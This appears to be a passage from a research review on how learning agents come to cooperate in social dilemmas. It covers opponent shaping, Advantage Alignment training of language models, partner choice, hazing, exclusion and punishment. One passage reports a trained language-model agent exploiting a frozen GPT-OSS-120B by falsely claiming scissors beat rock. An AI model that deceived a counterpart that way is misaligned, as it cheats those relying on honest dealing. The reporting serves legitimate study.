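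Weis and colleagues tested the predictive method that simulates the next 15 rounds and a standard policy-gradient method. With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then reproduced the process one step at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed policies. No single way of playing is best against all of these, so the agent learned to identify its partner's policy from the early rounds and switch to the best reply.
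2. They froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game, and the new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation its best reply.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and training then made both more cooperative from the start.

The evidence for steps 2 and 3 is stronger with the predictive method than with the standard method. In step 2, the agent earned more with the standard method (about 1.25 points a round, compared with about 0.9), but its strategy was irregular and looks less like ordinary extortion. In step 3, pairs trained with the standard method first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection.

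In one of two further experiments on what cooperation depended on, the researchers told the agent at the start of each game either the exact probabilities of its partner's fixed policy or that its partner was another learner. Agents trained with either method now ended up defecting against each other. An agent that already knows a fixed partner's policy can choose the best reply without watching how the partner plays, so it doesn't need to learn to adapt. Two agents that don't adapt to each other also can't extort each other, so they keep defecting.

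In the other experiment, the agents trained only with another learner and never with the fixed policies. They also ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, the researchers had also replaced the pretraining games with random sequences of actions, so either change could have caused the defection. But the standard method involved no pretraining and its agents defected too, which suggests that the lack of varied partners to adapt to was enough.

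Uncertainty about the partner therefore helped these agents cooperate, but they mostly defected once they recognised a partner with a fixed strategy that was not something like tit-for-tat. This protected them from partners that always defected, but it also led them to exploit partners that always cooperated.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could produce cooperation among language models, which already adapt to what is in their prompts and were trained on a wide variety of text. Their own agents were small networks that played only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

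### Training language models to reciprocate

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make language models less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in games against themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted into defection. The researchers had called the actions A and B to hide which game it was. The models also became greedy in two games about dividing items.

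In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

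If both players always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they always let the player with the winning hand take all ten, the average is 50. The trained models honestly told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) to train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action is for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Duque and colleagues assume that a partner is more likely to choose actions it expects to earn more from. An agent can therefore encourage actions that benefit it by treating the partner well afterwards, and discourage harmful ones by treating the partner badly.

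Advantage Alignment builds this into the credit that an agent receives for each action during training. If A is the agent's advantage and B the partner's, the credit in round t is

A_t + β · γ · B_t · S

where S is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages, with each A_k multiplied by γ^(t−k) so that recent rounds count more. The number β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is slightly below 1. Since the added term multiplies the agent's past results by the partner's present benefit, its effect depends on the signs of both.

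| | Action helps the partner | Action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has done well recently | More likely | Less likely |
| Agent has done badly recently | Less likely | More likely |

Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for the partner, an S of 2 gives a credit of −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 0.8, so training makes cooperation more likely. An S of −2 gives a credit of −2.8, so training makes cooperation less likely. Over many games, this produces a policy close to tit-for-tat.

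Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two players' advantages together. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters in the agent, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment changes only the credit given to each action in an ordinary policy-gradient update. It needs the partner's rewards during training, but not afterwards.

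Piche and colleagues compared three ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split. Greedy agents learned from their own reward, and joint-reward agents learned from the sum of both players' rewards. The table gives average points per round over eight training runs.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
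| Joint-reward | Joint-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint-reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Joint-reward agents do best with each other, but a greedy partner earns even more by exploiting them. A greedy agent gets 30.0 from an Advantage Alignment agent, compared with the 41.6 that two Advantage Alignment agents earn together, so exploiting such an agent earns less than cooperating with it. However, Advantage Alignment agents take somewhat more than their share from joint-reward agents. In the other game about dividing items, where both players know how much each item is worth to the other, Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 points to an unconditional cooperator's 102.7.

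A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new one to earn as much as possible against it. Piche and colleagues first did this with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit it. In some games, the new agent claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, was also exploitable in a single training run. Both models date from 2025 and ran with low reasoning effort, so current models may be harder to mislead. When the researchers froze Advantage Alignment agents instead, the new agents learned to cooperate with them.

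However, the training was not reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the averages in the table include them. The results also cover only Qwen models. When the researchers trained Olmo 3, a model from another family, with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed answers. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the games about dividing items.

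### Forcing an agent to defect

Cooperation in self-play doesn't show that agents would retaliate. A direct test is to take control of one agent, make it defect and watch how its partner replies. The reply can deter exploiters only if it leaves the defector worse off than continued cooperation would have. The partner should also return to cooperation when the defector does, or one mistake could end cooperation for good. Economists test pricing software similarly, by forcing one program to cut its price.

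Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied forced defection to agents that had learned to trade food. Four agents with separate neural networks gather fruit and greens by day and wait around a campfire at night, because they lose reward for standing in the dark. An agent gets 1 point for each step in which it eats both foods and 0.1 if it has only one. Each corner of the map holds one kind of food, so agents usually return with only that kind. The game has no trading action, but an agent can put down half a unit of food or pick up what lies on its square.

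The agents kept their food to themselves for about 55,000 training iterations, then began to exchange it. In four of the five training runs, they settled into two trading pairs. The partners in each pair stood a square apart, each put down some food, and then they swapped places to collect it.

Garbus and Pollack made each agent try to cheat its partner in two ways. The agent either put food down and took it back once its partner had made an offer, or went for the partner's food without offering any. In all eight pairs, the partner always took its food back in time, stepping back to its old square if necessary. It could do this because the agents kept a square apart, which let it reach its own offer before the cheater did.

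The agents' caution is striking because they would have lost little by being cheated. An agent loses about 0.5 points when it loses half a unit of food and gains about 4.5 from a completed exchange, so it could be cheated several times for each successful trade and still gain overall. Garbus and Pollack suggest that agents defend their food so strongly because this gives partners a reason to make an offer in return.

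The test clearly shows conditional cooperation but provides weaker evidence of retaliation. An agent that takes back its offer prevents a loss in the current exchange, whereas retaliation would mean refusing later exchanges because of an earlier defection. The agents defended themselves so quickly that they never had a completed theft to retaliate against.

The same distinction may explain how these agents learned to reciprocate. Each learned from its own reward using an ordinary policy-gradient method. An agent here can make a small offer, watch its partner and withdraw the offer if necessary, so trying out cooperation is much less risky than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent has to commit to cooperating before it sees what its partner does.

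The agents were less careful with outsiders. When Garbus and Pollack sent an agent from the other pair to interfere, it took food from seven of the eight pairs. After a theft, some pairs stopped trading and others ignored the thief. When the researchers kept agents' usual partners away, some agents traded nearly as much as usual with an agent from the other pair, and others did not trade at all. The agents had learned to defend against one kind of cheating by one familiar partner, and this defence may not protect them from other exploiters.

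### Mistakes, larger groups and the choice of partners

Agents that judge a partner's intentions can also turn an accident into a lasting conflict. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) examines agents that sometimes act by mistake and that retaliate once they believe their partner is hostile. When two such agents play, an accident can lead one to retaliate. The other correctly recognises the retaliation as deliberate and retaliates in turn, so accurate judgement makes the conflict worse. Play recovers if the partner is a tit-for-tat player, which holds no beliefs about intentions. These agents calculate explicit beliefs, unlike the networks that Weis and colleagues trained, so the result suggests that learned inference might fail in the same way but does not prove it.

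Most of the evidence comes from two-player games, where an agent always knows who defected. Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment in a seven-player game in which apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploitative baseline scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, and the best alternative method reached 0.94. The copies also kept more apple bushes alive for longer. The researchers selected the best of ten trained agents for this test, so the score reflects the method's best result rather than its typical one. It also doesn't show whether the copies retaliated against the exploiters or only harvested more carefully themselves.

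With Advantage Alignment, retaliation is still hard to aim in a group. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out the formula for several players, which multiplies the agent's past results by the present advantage of every other player and adds up the products. The past results measure how well the agent has done but not who was responsible, so after a loss to one exploiter, the resulting term discourages the agent from helping anyone, including those who cooperated.

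Researchers also choose which partners an agent meets in training, and the results of these experiments depend heavily on that choice. Meulemans and colleagues needed some partners to be naive learners, and Weis and colleagues needed partners with random fixed policies in half of the games. Researchers wouldn't control this for an agent in use, which would meet whatever partners other people had built.

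Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, try to make agents depend less on assumptions about their partners by training a neural network to serve as the update rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own experience, including the partner's visible actions, to determine how to change the agent's policy. Once trained, it needs no access to the partner's policy, rewards or way of learning. In tournaments covering five games, it achieved the best average score against established methods, some of which do have such access.

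Training the rule still required a chosen mix of partners. In the first stage, 40 percent of the training was against copies of the agent, 40 percent against naive learners, 10 percent against partners that almost always cooperated, and 10 percent against partners that almost always defected. When the agent played a copy of itself, each was rewarded with the average of their two payoffs. Cooperation between copies is therefore weak evidence that selfish rewards alone are enough to produce cooperation.

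Lee and colleagues then added six rounds of training against exploiters. In each round, they froze the rule and trained an opponent to earn as much as possible against it. This exploiter could see the agent's current policy and chose its own policy only after the agent had updated. They then added the exploiter to the pool of partners and resumed training the rule. This method can find exploiters that researchers might not think of, but it can prepare the agent only for the kinds it finds.

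## How leaving exploiters sustains cooperation

In most of the experiments described so far, an agent cannot leave its partner, so it can respond to exploitation only by defecting in return. Cooperation then depends on retaliation, which can turn a single mistake into a long run of mutual defection and, in a group, also hurts other cooperators.

According to a third view, selfish agents learn to cooperate mainly because they can choose their partners and leave bad ones. Choosing partners is easier to learn than retaliating. An agent only has to learn that some partners bring it more reward than others, and even a defector can learn this because it earns more from cooperators. Once agents seek out cooperators, an agent that cooperates gets more or better partners. Satisfied cooperators also stay together, so exploiters increasingly have to play with each other.

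The option to leave also lets an exploiter escape before its partner retaliates. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary model to weigh this against the benefit of leaving exploiters. Their simulated populations evolved substantially more cooperation with the option to leave than without it, partly because cooperators ended up together more often than they would have by chance.

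### Choosing partners by their last action

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that partner choice can lead selfish learners to cooperate. Each of their 20 agents had two neural networks that learned Q-values, one for choosing a partner and one for playing. In every round, each agent chose another to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with, and the chosen agent could not refuse. The payoffs were standard, except that exploiting a cooperator scored 4 instead of 5. All agents could see each agent's most recent move.

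When the researchers matched agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, because they had not yet learned how to choose. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick agents who had just cooperated and then defect against them. Exploitation rose, but cooperators played more games than defectors and sometimes met each other.

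From about episode 5,000, agents learned to defect against partners whose last action was defection. Exploitation fell steeply, and mutual cooperation overtook it around episode 10,000. By then, 90 percent of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their previous game. The population had mostly settled by episode 15,000, and tit-for-tat was the most common policy.

Agents in this experiment could choose their partners but still needed to retaliate. An exploiter could pick a cooperator, who then had to play, so only tit-for-tat limited the exploiter's gains. Partner choice made cooperation worthwhile early enough for tit-for-tat to spread. This version of tit-for-tat copies what the partner last did to anyone, so it needs more information than the usual version but lets an agent retaliate against an exploiter it has never met.

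An agent that retaliated by defecting against an exploiter had that defection on its own record in the next round, so fewer agents picked it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this and earned the most while tit-for-tat was spreading, although they relied on the retaliators to keep exploiters in check. They were free riding, like cooperators who let others give up some of their own payoff to punish. Punishment and partner selection can still work together. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) found more cooperation with both than with punishment alone.

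The result also depended on how often agents explored by trying random actions. Agents that explored more went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. Those that explored too little failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### Leaving for a stranger

Choosing from a list of everyone's past actions is a strong form of partner selection. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) tested a weaker form, in which agents could only leave a partner and be matched at random with another. The agents learned tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat together. But they could still see a new partner's previous move, so an exploiter could not fully hide its past behavior by changing partners.

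Russell and colleagues removed that information. Their 20 Q-learners played episodes of 20 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, both partners decided whether to stay, and if either left, both went into a pool for random rematching. Each agent had to learn what to do in seven situations. In three, it chose whether to cooperate with a stranger, a known partner who had just cooperated, or one who had just defected. In the other four, it chose whether to leave a partner who had cooperated or defected, after either the first round or a later one.

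The agents' policies changed in five phases.

| Episodes | First round with a partner | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents learn to defect, then stay whatever happened or leave a partner who cooperated | Most agents leave whatever happened |
| 100–10,000 | Little change | Defection grows, and some agents adopt Out-for-Tat |
| 10,000–100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the main rule for leaving |
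| 100,000–1 million | Little change | Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat replace always-defect |
| After 1 million | Most agents defect, then stay | Agents mix always-cooperate with tit-for-tat, and Out-for-Tat with always staying |

Defecting against a stranger is easy to learn, since the stranger cannot know or respond to what the agent did before. Staying after that first defection also makes sense, because the present partner may cooperate next, while almost every new partner would defect, so leaving would probably lead to another round of mutual defection. Some agents learned the opposite rule early on and left partners who had cooperated, which let them exploit a partner and leave before it could retaliate.

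Agents learned to leave defectors before most of them learned to cooperate. Once Out-for-Tat was common, an agent that defected in a later round usually lost its partner and had to start again with a hostile stranger. Cooperating kept the partner and earned 3 points a round, so agents learned to do it.

Mutual cooperation reached about 75 percent of rounds after 5 million episodes and stayed there. Russell and colleagues examined one run agent by agent and found that, by then, cooperators had paired off and the remaining defectors could exploit only each other. When the researchers matched agents at random after every round, defection took over. This experiment supports the view that leaving exploiters sustains cooperation more strongly than Anastassacos and colleagues' work does, because the agents cooperated without a public record. But retaliation was also part of the result, since many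 agents used tit-for-tat with partners they kept.

### Why a harsh first meeting deters exploiters

Researchers call the opening rounds of mutual defection a hazing period. An exploiter misses the gains from cooperation during this period each time it moves to a new partner, while an agent that keeps its partner goes through hazing only once.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, calculate how long hazing must last in a simpler model. Each agent follows a fixed sequence of actions, and a pair goes back to the start of the sequence whenever the two agents' actions differ. If the sequence is one defection followed by endless cooperation, two agents that follow it earn 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on. An agent that also defects in the second round restarts the sequence each time and earns 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on. This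 averages 3 points, so very patient agents gain nothing in the long run by continuing to cooperate.

With two rounds of hazing, the exploiter earns 1, 1, 5 and then starts again, for an average of 2.33. Loyalty now pays. In general, the gain from exploiting a partner once has to be smaller than the cost of the hazing that follows. If exploiting a cooperator pays T, mutual cooperation R and mutual defection P, the number of hazing rounds n must satisfy

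n · (R − P) > T − R

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this becomes 2n > 2, so n has to be at least 2.

Yet most of the Q-learners defected for only one round and still cooperated afterwards, probably because exploiters could not rely on new partners to cooperate. Over 20 rounds, an agent that stays with one cooperative partner after the first defection earns 58 points. An agent that exploits each partner in the second round and then leaves earns 60 if every new partner cooperates in that round, but only 56 on average if one in ten of them defects. An exploiter looking for a new partner also meets mostly agents whose partnerships have failed, because satisfied cooperators stay with their partners.

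With hazing, both agents still lose 2 points in each new partnership, even if both intend to cooperate. In the Q-learning experiment, about a quarter of the agents were still changing partners each round, so about one round in four was a first meeting. This probably accounts for most of the gap between 75 percent and full cooperation.

Giving agents more detailed policies did not reduce this loss. When Russell and colleagues let agents learn separate behaviour for the first, second and later rounds, most defected in both of the first two. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60 percent after 10 million episodes. The researchers think the larger set of policies, together with frequent switching, made it harder for agents to tell which policies would do well in the long run.

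The model of fixed sequences also suggests that populations tend to settle on more hazing than they need. With sequences of seven actions and the same payoffs, very patient agents have 17 equilibria. One is permanent defection, and the other 16 begin with at least two defections and end in cooperation. The best of these switches to cooperation after two rounds, but simulated populations more often reached sequences with longer hazing. A sequence that cooperates early does badly while many others still defect in those rounds.

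### Why leaving works only if agents differ

In these experiments, agents could both retaliate and leave, so it is hard to tell how much leaving contributes to cooperation. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) isolate the effect of leaving in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* by studying agents that cannot retaliate. Each agent's policy is a single probability of cooperating, regardless of what its partner has done. The agents also don't learn when to leave. A pair stays together only if both cooperated, as it would if both partners used Out-for-Tat. Otherwise, the learning agent gets a new partner at random.

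As before, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. In a two-round game, cooperating in the first round can help the agent only by getting it a better partner in the second. Let y be a partner's probability of cooperating, μ its mean in the population, and Var its variance, which measures how much agents differ.

If the agent defects in the first round, it gets a random partner for the second, who cooperates with probability μ. If it cooperates, there are two possibilities. With probability y, the partner also cooperates, so the pair stays together and the partner cooperates again with probability y. With probability 1 − y, the partner defects and the agent gets a random replacement. Averaged over all partners, the probability that the agent's second partner cooperates is

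E[y² + (1 − y)·μ] = E[y²] + μ − μ² = μ + Var

The last step uses the definition of variance, Var = E[y²] − μ². Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the chance of meeting cooperation in the second by exactly Var, which is worth b·Var. It costs c. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings nothing back, because the game is over. The total gain from cooperating is

−c + b·Var − c = b·Var − 2c

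For example, suppose half the agents cooperate 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. The average is 50 percent and the variance is 0.16. A partner who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first group, and will cooperate again with probability 0.82. An agent that cooperates in the first round keeps such a partner half the time and otherwise draws a new one, so its second-round partner cooperates with probability 0.66, compared with 0.50 for an agent that defects.

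In a uniform population, the variance is zero. A partner who has just cooperated is then no better than a stranger, because both have the same policy and their actions differ only by chance. Keeping that partner therefore has no value, and neither does the option to leave. The gain from cooperating is −2c, so every agent learns to defect more. If the agents stay identical as they learn, they can't return to cooperating.

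Differences between agents are not enough to sustain cooperation if c is too large relative to b. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, which a population reaches if half its agents always cooperate and the other half never do. The formula can therefore be positive only if b > 8c. Russell and colleagues state a weaker requirement, b > 4c, which accounts for what an agent gives up by cooperating in the first round but not in the second.

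Longer games relax the requirement, because only cooperation in the last round goes unrewarded. In a three-round game, cooperating in either of the first two rounds improves the agent's next partner, and a good partner from the first round may stay until the third. The same steps give a gain of at least 2b·Var − 3c, so at the highest variance, b above 6c is enough. Russell and colleagues prove that cooperating never gives an agent worse later partners on average, however long the game, so if cooperation leaves an agent better off over two rounds, it also does over more.

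In the paper, the opposite rule, under which a pair stays together only if both defected, surprisingly produces the same gain of b·Var over two rounds. An agent that defects then risks being stuck with another defector, while one that cooperates always gets a new partner. Both rules work because an agent's own behaviour affects the quality of its next partner. If pairs always stay together or always separate, this link disappears, and the population ends in defection.

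To check the theory, Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents playing two-round games with b = 3 and c = 0.1, for which the formula requires a variance above 0.067. One population began with a variance of 0.05, but under Out-for-Tat it still split into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected. The formula describes the average direction of learning, so chance differences in what agents experienced probably raised the variance above that threshold. In another test, all agents started by cooperating half the time. A group of cooperators formed when the learning rate was high, because large updates made the agents' strategies diverge.

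This fits Wolfe and Plotkin's finding that a population of reciprocators needs variety to escape defection. But if nearly everyone comes to cooperate, the variance falls again, and so does the reward for cooperating. Out-for-Tat can therefore sustain a mixture of cooperators and exploiters without retaliation, but it does not eliminate the exploiters.

### Driving others off a shared resource

Agents that share a resource may be able to shut others out of it instead of leaving. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues studied this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), using 12 Q-learning agents that collected apples on a map. Apples regrew faster when more uncollected apples were nearby, and not at all when none were. Agents could also fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing it earned nothing and took time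 away from collecting.

For about 900 episodes, the agents harvested too poorly to exhaust the apples, and they stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as much as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. As they fired more often, the total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents exhausted the apples much more often.

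The apples had time to regrow because some agents were out of the game at any moment, which left fewer harvesting. The agents had not learned restraint towards each other, and they did not aim the beam at those who had taken too much. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, by contrast, contributors exclude defectors and share what is left.

To see who benefits, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the 12 agents use the beam. It learned to hold a small territory and keep the others out. It left enough apples there for the stock to regrow, since nobody else could take them. That agent benefited, while the other 11 exhausted most of the rest of the map and collected less.

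Exclusion also led to inequality when all the agents had the beam. On maps with walled regions, rewards were most unequal where each region had a single entrance, which made it easy to defend. The first agent to learn to keep others out took the largest share for a long time. Others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but not if one region was richer than the rest. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

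The agents also fired the beam more than was good for the group. In an analysis of trained policies on the open map, an agent always earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that did not, so in equilibrium every agent used it. The group did best when seven agents did not use the beam.

### Information and networks that help exploiters

Knowing more about others should make it easier to avoid exploiters, but exploiters can use the same information to find victims. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tested this with 32 agents that chose their partners and could see those partners' recent actions. In some runs, each agent could also identify every other agent and so learn to treat each one differently.

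When agents saw only a partner's last action, also showing them the partner's identity sharply reduced cooperation. Fewer than 30 percent of games ended in mutual cooperation, and the share was still falling slowly at the end of training. Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each side has to learn. An exploiter needs to find one good victim and learn to defect against it, while a cooperator attracts many partners, including several exploiters, and has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. Without identities, a cooperator can learn one rule for everyone who has just defected.

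Showing the agents a partner's last five or ten actions raised mutual cooperation above 50 percent, which was not significantly different from the level in runs without identities. Agents relied less on a partner's identity when they had more evidence of its behavior. But longer records also delayed cooperation. In the runs without identities, it took about 100,000 rounds to peak when agents saw five or ten actions, and about half as long when they saw one. From a single cooperative action, exploiters could not tell a tit-for-tat player from an agent that always cooperates. A longer record shows a tit-for-tat player's past retaliation, so exploiters learned to avoid such players and choose agents that always cooperate.

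These results weaken the claim that selfish agents will cooperate as long as they can choose their partners. But the agents had to learn about each individual from scratch, so the results don't show that knowing identities is always harmful. An agent that could apply a general rule such as "do not trust anyone who has exploited me" might use identities better.

Son and colleagues also studied agents that could not choose their partners. Each agent played random neighbours in a fixed network, and the researchers generated 100 networks of each of three types. Agents defected more often in networks with more links. In one type, where every pair of agents had the same chance of being linked, most networks ended in complete mutual defection once that chance was above 20 percent.

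An agent with many neighbours rarely plays the same one twice in a row. If it defects, its partner will probably retaliate against someone else, much as if the chance of another round, δ, were low. McAvoy and colleagues found instead that frequent partner changes helped cooperation, but their agents played a long game with each partner before moving on. Changing partners between games exposes an agent to different policies without letting it escape retaliation within a game.

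The shape of the network mattered even when the average number of neighbours stayed at four, so the number of neighbours cannot be the whole explanation. Defection was more common in networks where a short chain of links connected any two agents. Son and colleagues suggest that defection passes from neighbour to neighbour, so it spreads faster through such networks.

Agents in a fixed network may still be able to refuse to play. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed agents on a grid and let each choose which of its four neighbours to play. Neighbours played only if both agreed. An agent had to make the same move against all its partners in a round, so it could not retaliate against one while cooperating with the rest, but it could refuse to play that one. The agents learned to prefer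 cooperative neighbours, and cooperators formed clusters.

Two features of the study made this easier. A cooperator earned 0 whether it played a defector or didn't play at all, so it lost nothing by turning a defector away. The agents also learned partly by comparing their own payoffs with the population's average payoff for the other action, which is more information than a purely selfish learner has.

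### Whether excluded agents can reform

Leaving after one defection may shut out agents that would have cooperated given time. This did not prevent reform among the Q-learners. Nearly all of them learned to defect at first, but most later came to cooperate in longer partnerships because they kept losing partners when they defected. They also had no lasting reputation to overcome, so an agent that had started cooperating could prove itself to its next partner from the second round on.

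Learning to cooperate is probably harder for an exploiter that starts late. Once the cooperators have paired off, most agents looking for a partner are defectors. A former exploiter that tries cooperating with them earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, and may learn to defect again before it meets an agent that would cooperate in return.

Agents that almost always defect also learn slowly. In the policy-gradient model, an agent's learning speed is proportional to x²(1 − x)², where x is its probability of cooperating. An agent that cooperates 5 percent of the time learns about 28 times more slowly than one that cooperates half the time, because it rarely finds out what cooperation would earn. Some defectors may therefore keep defecting even when cooperating would earn them more.

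Under Out-for-Tat, a pair also breaks up when a good partner defects by mistake, and both players go through hazing again. This can still do less damage than retaliation. Two tit-for-tat players that fall into alternating defection each lose half a point a round until another mistake ends it. If they leave instead, each loses 2 points, provided the next partner cooperates after one round of hazing. Leaving is therefore better if the alternating defection would have lasted more than four rounds.

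Players can also withdraw temporarily. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) examines models in which players can sit out after mutual defection, collect a small safe payoff and then resume cooperation. In these models, a small incentive to sit out was enough to produce almost full cooperation. The pause ends the exploitation without forcing either player to find a new partner.

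How quickly an agent can return also depends on what others remember. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, one cooperative action erased an agent's bad record, which gave an immediate second chance to reformed agents but also to exploiters who cooperated only once. A record of ten actions would be harder to fake, but a reformed agent would have to cooperate ten times before its past actions dropped off the record. Perolat and colleagues' territory owner drove other agents away however carefully they harvested, so they could not return by behaving better.

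## The view that cooperation needs punishment, reputation or contracts

Retaliation and leaving both work less well outside a lasting pair. In a group, retaliation also hurts other cooperators, and Out-for-Tat lets the exploiter find a new partner who doesn't know its history. According to a fourth view, agents in these situations need a shared way to deter defection, such as punishment, a reputation that follows each agent from partner to partner, or enforced contracts.

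The strongest version of this view holds that punishment, reputation or contracts can sustain cooperation whatever the agents are like. Tewolde and colleagues point out that people can prompt or train language models to be considerate, but that this relies on well-meaning users and developers doing so. If the rules make defection unprofitable, even a purely selfish agent has a reason to cooperate. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that safety research should therefore evaluate societies of agents as governed systems, not only as collections of well-behaved models.

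One experiment suggests that reciprocity alone is not enough for cooperation. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi trained Q-learning agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs that lasted ten rounds. When the agents could respond to earlier moves and to a public record of everyone's behaviour, but could neither punish nor choose partners, they all ended up defecting. Because the experiment removed both options at once, it doesn't show that punishment is necessary, and Anastassacos and colleagues' agents came to cooperate by choosing partners, without punishment.

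### Why punishing exploiters is itself a dilemma

Costly punishment has its own free riders, the cooperators who benefit from it but never punish. Punishing them creates the same problem again, because some agents will leave others to bear the cost of punishing the non-punishers. One solution is for everyone to pay into a common enforcement fund before the game starts, which reveals who hasn't paid. Punishers can also receive a reward or earn a good reputation that attracts better partners.

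Dasgupta and Musolesi tested reputation and rewards in populations of five agents. After each round, an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), or two uninvolved agents could each punish one of the players (third-party punishment). Some populations had both. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. If the target had just defected, the punisher also received a reward. Each agent also had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector. It fell by 1 when the agent defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In half of the set-ups, agents could use these scores to choose partners.

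When the reward for punishing a defector was 7 points, for a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection. A better reputation and the chance to attract better partners did not make up for the loss. When the reward was 12 points, for a net gain of 2, every population came to cooperate.

These agents therefore learned to punish only when doing so increased their own reward, which sidesteps the free-rider problem among punishers. Someone still has to judge which punishments are justified and provide a reward four times as large as the defector's loss. The experiment is better evidence that cooperation needs a shared institution than that selfish learners will enforce cooperation on their own.

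Even with the reward, agents trained with direct punishment at first punished cooperators as well as defectors, which gave nobody a reason to cooperate. But because there were so many defectors, agents soon learned that punishing them earned the reward, and cooperation rose rapidly from about episode 350. As defectors became rare, punishment became rare too, and about a tenth of the agents kept defecting.

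Third-party punishment led to cooperation sooner than direct punishment did, and to more of it. Combining the two led to the most cooperation, and the soonest. But agents in these populations never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defection declined before all the agents had met enough defectors to learn to tell them from cooperators. This mistaken punishment reduced payoffs so much that the populations with the most cooperation earned the least. Direct punishment combined with partner choice produced the highest total payoff.

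Without partner choice, populations that used direct punishment went through small waves of free riding and renewed punishment. Partner choice steadied these populations, and their agents came to prefer partners who punished defectors. However, letting agents see a target's reputation when deciding whether to punish it caused defection to spread. Punishment worked better when it depended only on what the target had just done.

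### How agents learn whom to rate badly

In that experiment, the researchers decided which actions would raise or lower an agent's reputation. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agents learned this for themselves. Each of 400 agents on a grid played a social dilemma with its four neighbours, making the same move against all of them. Every agent had one neural network to choose its move and another to rate its neighbours from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). An agent's reputation was a running average of the ratings it received.

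Reputation mattered because it changed the reward from which an agent learned:

reward = [β + (1 − β) · reputation] · payoff

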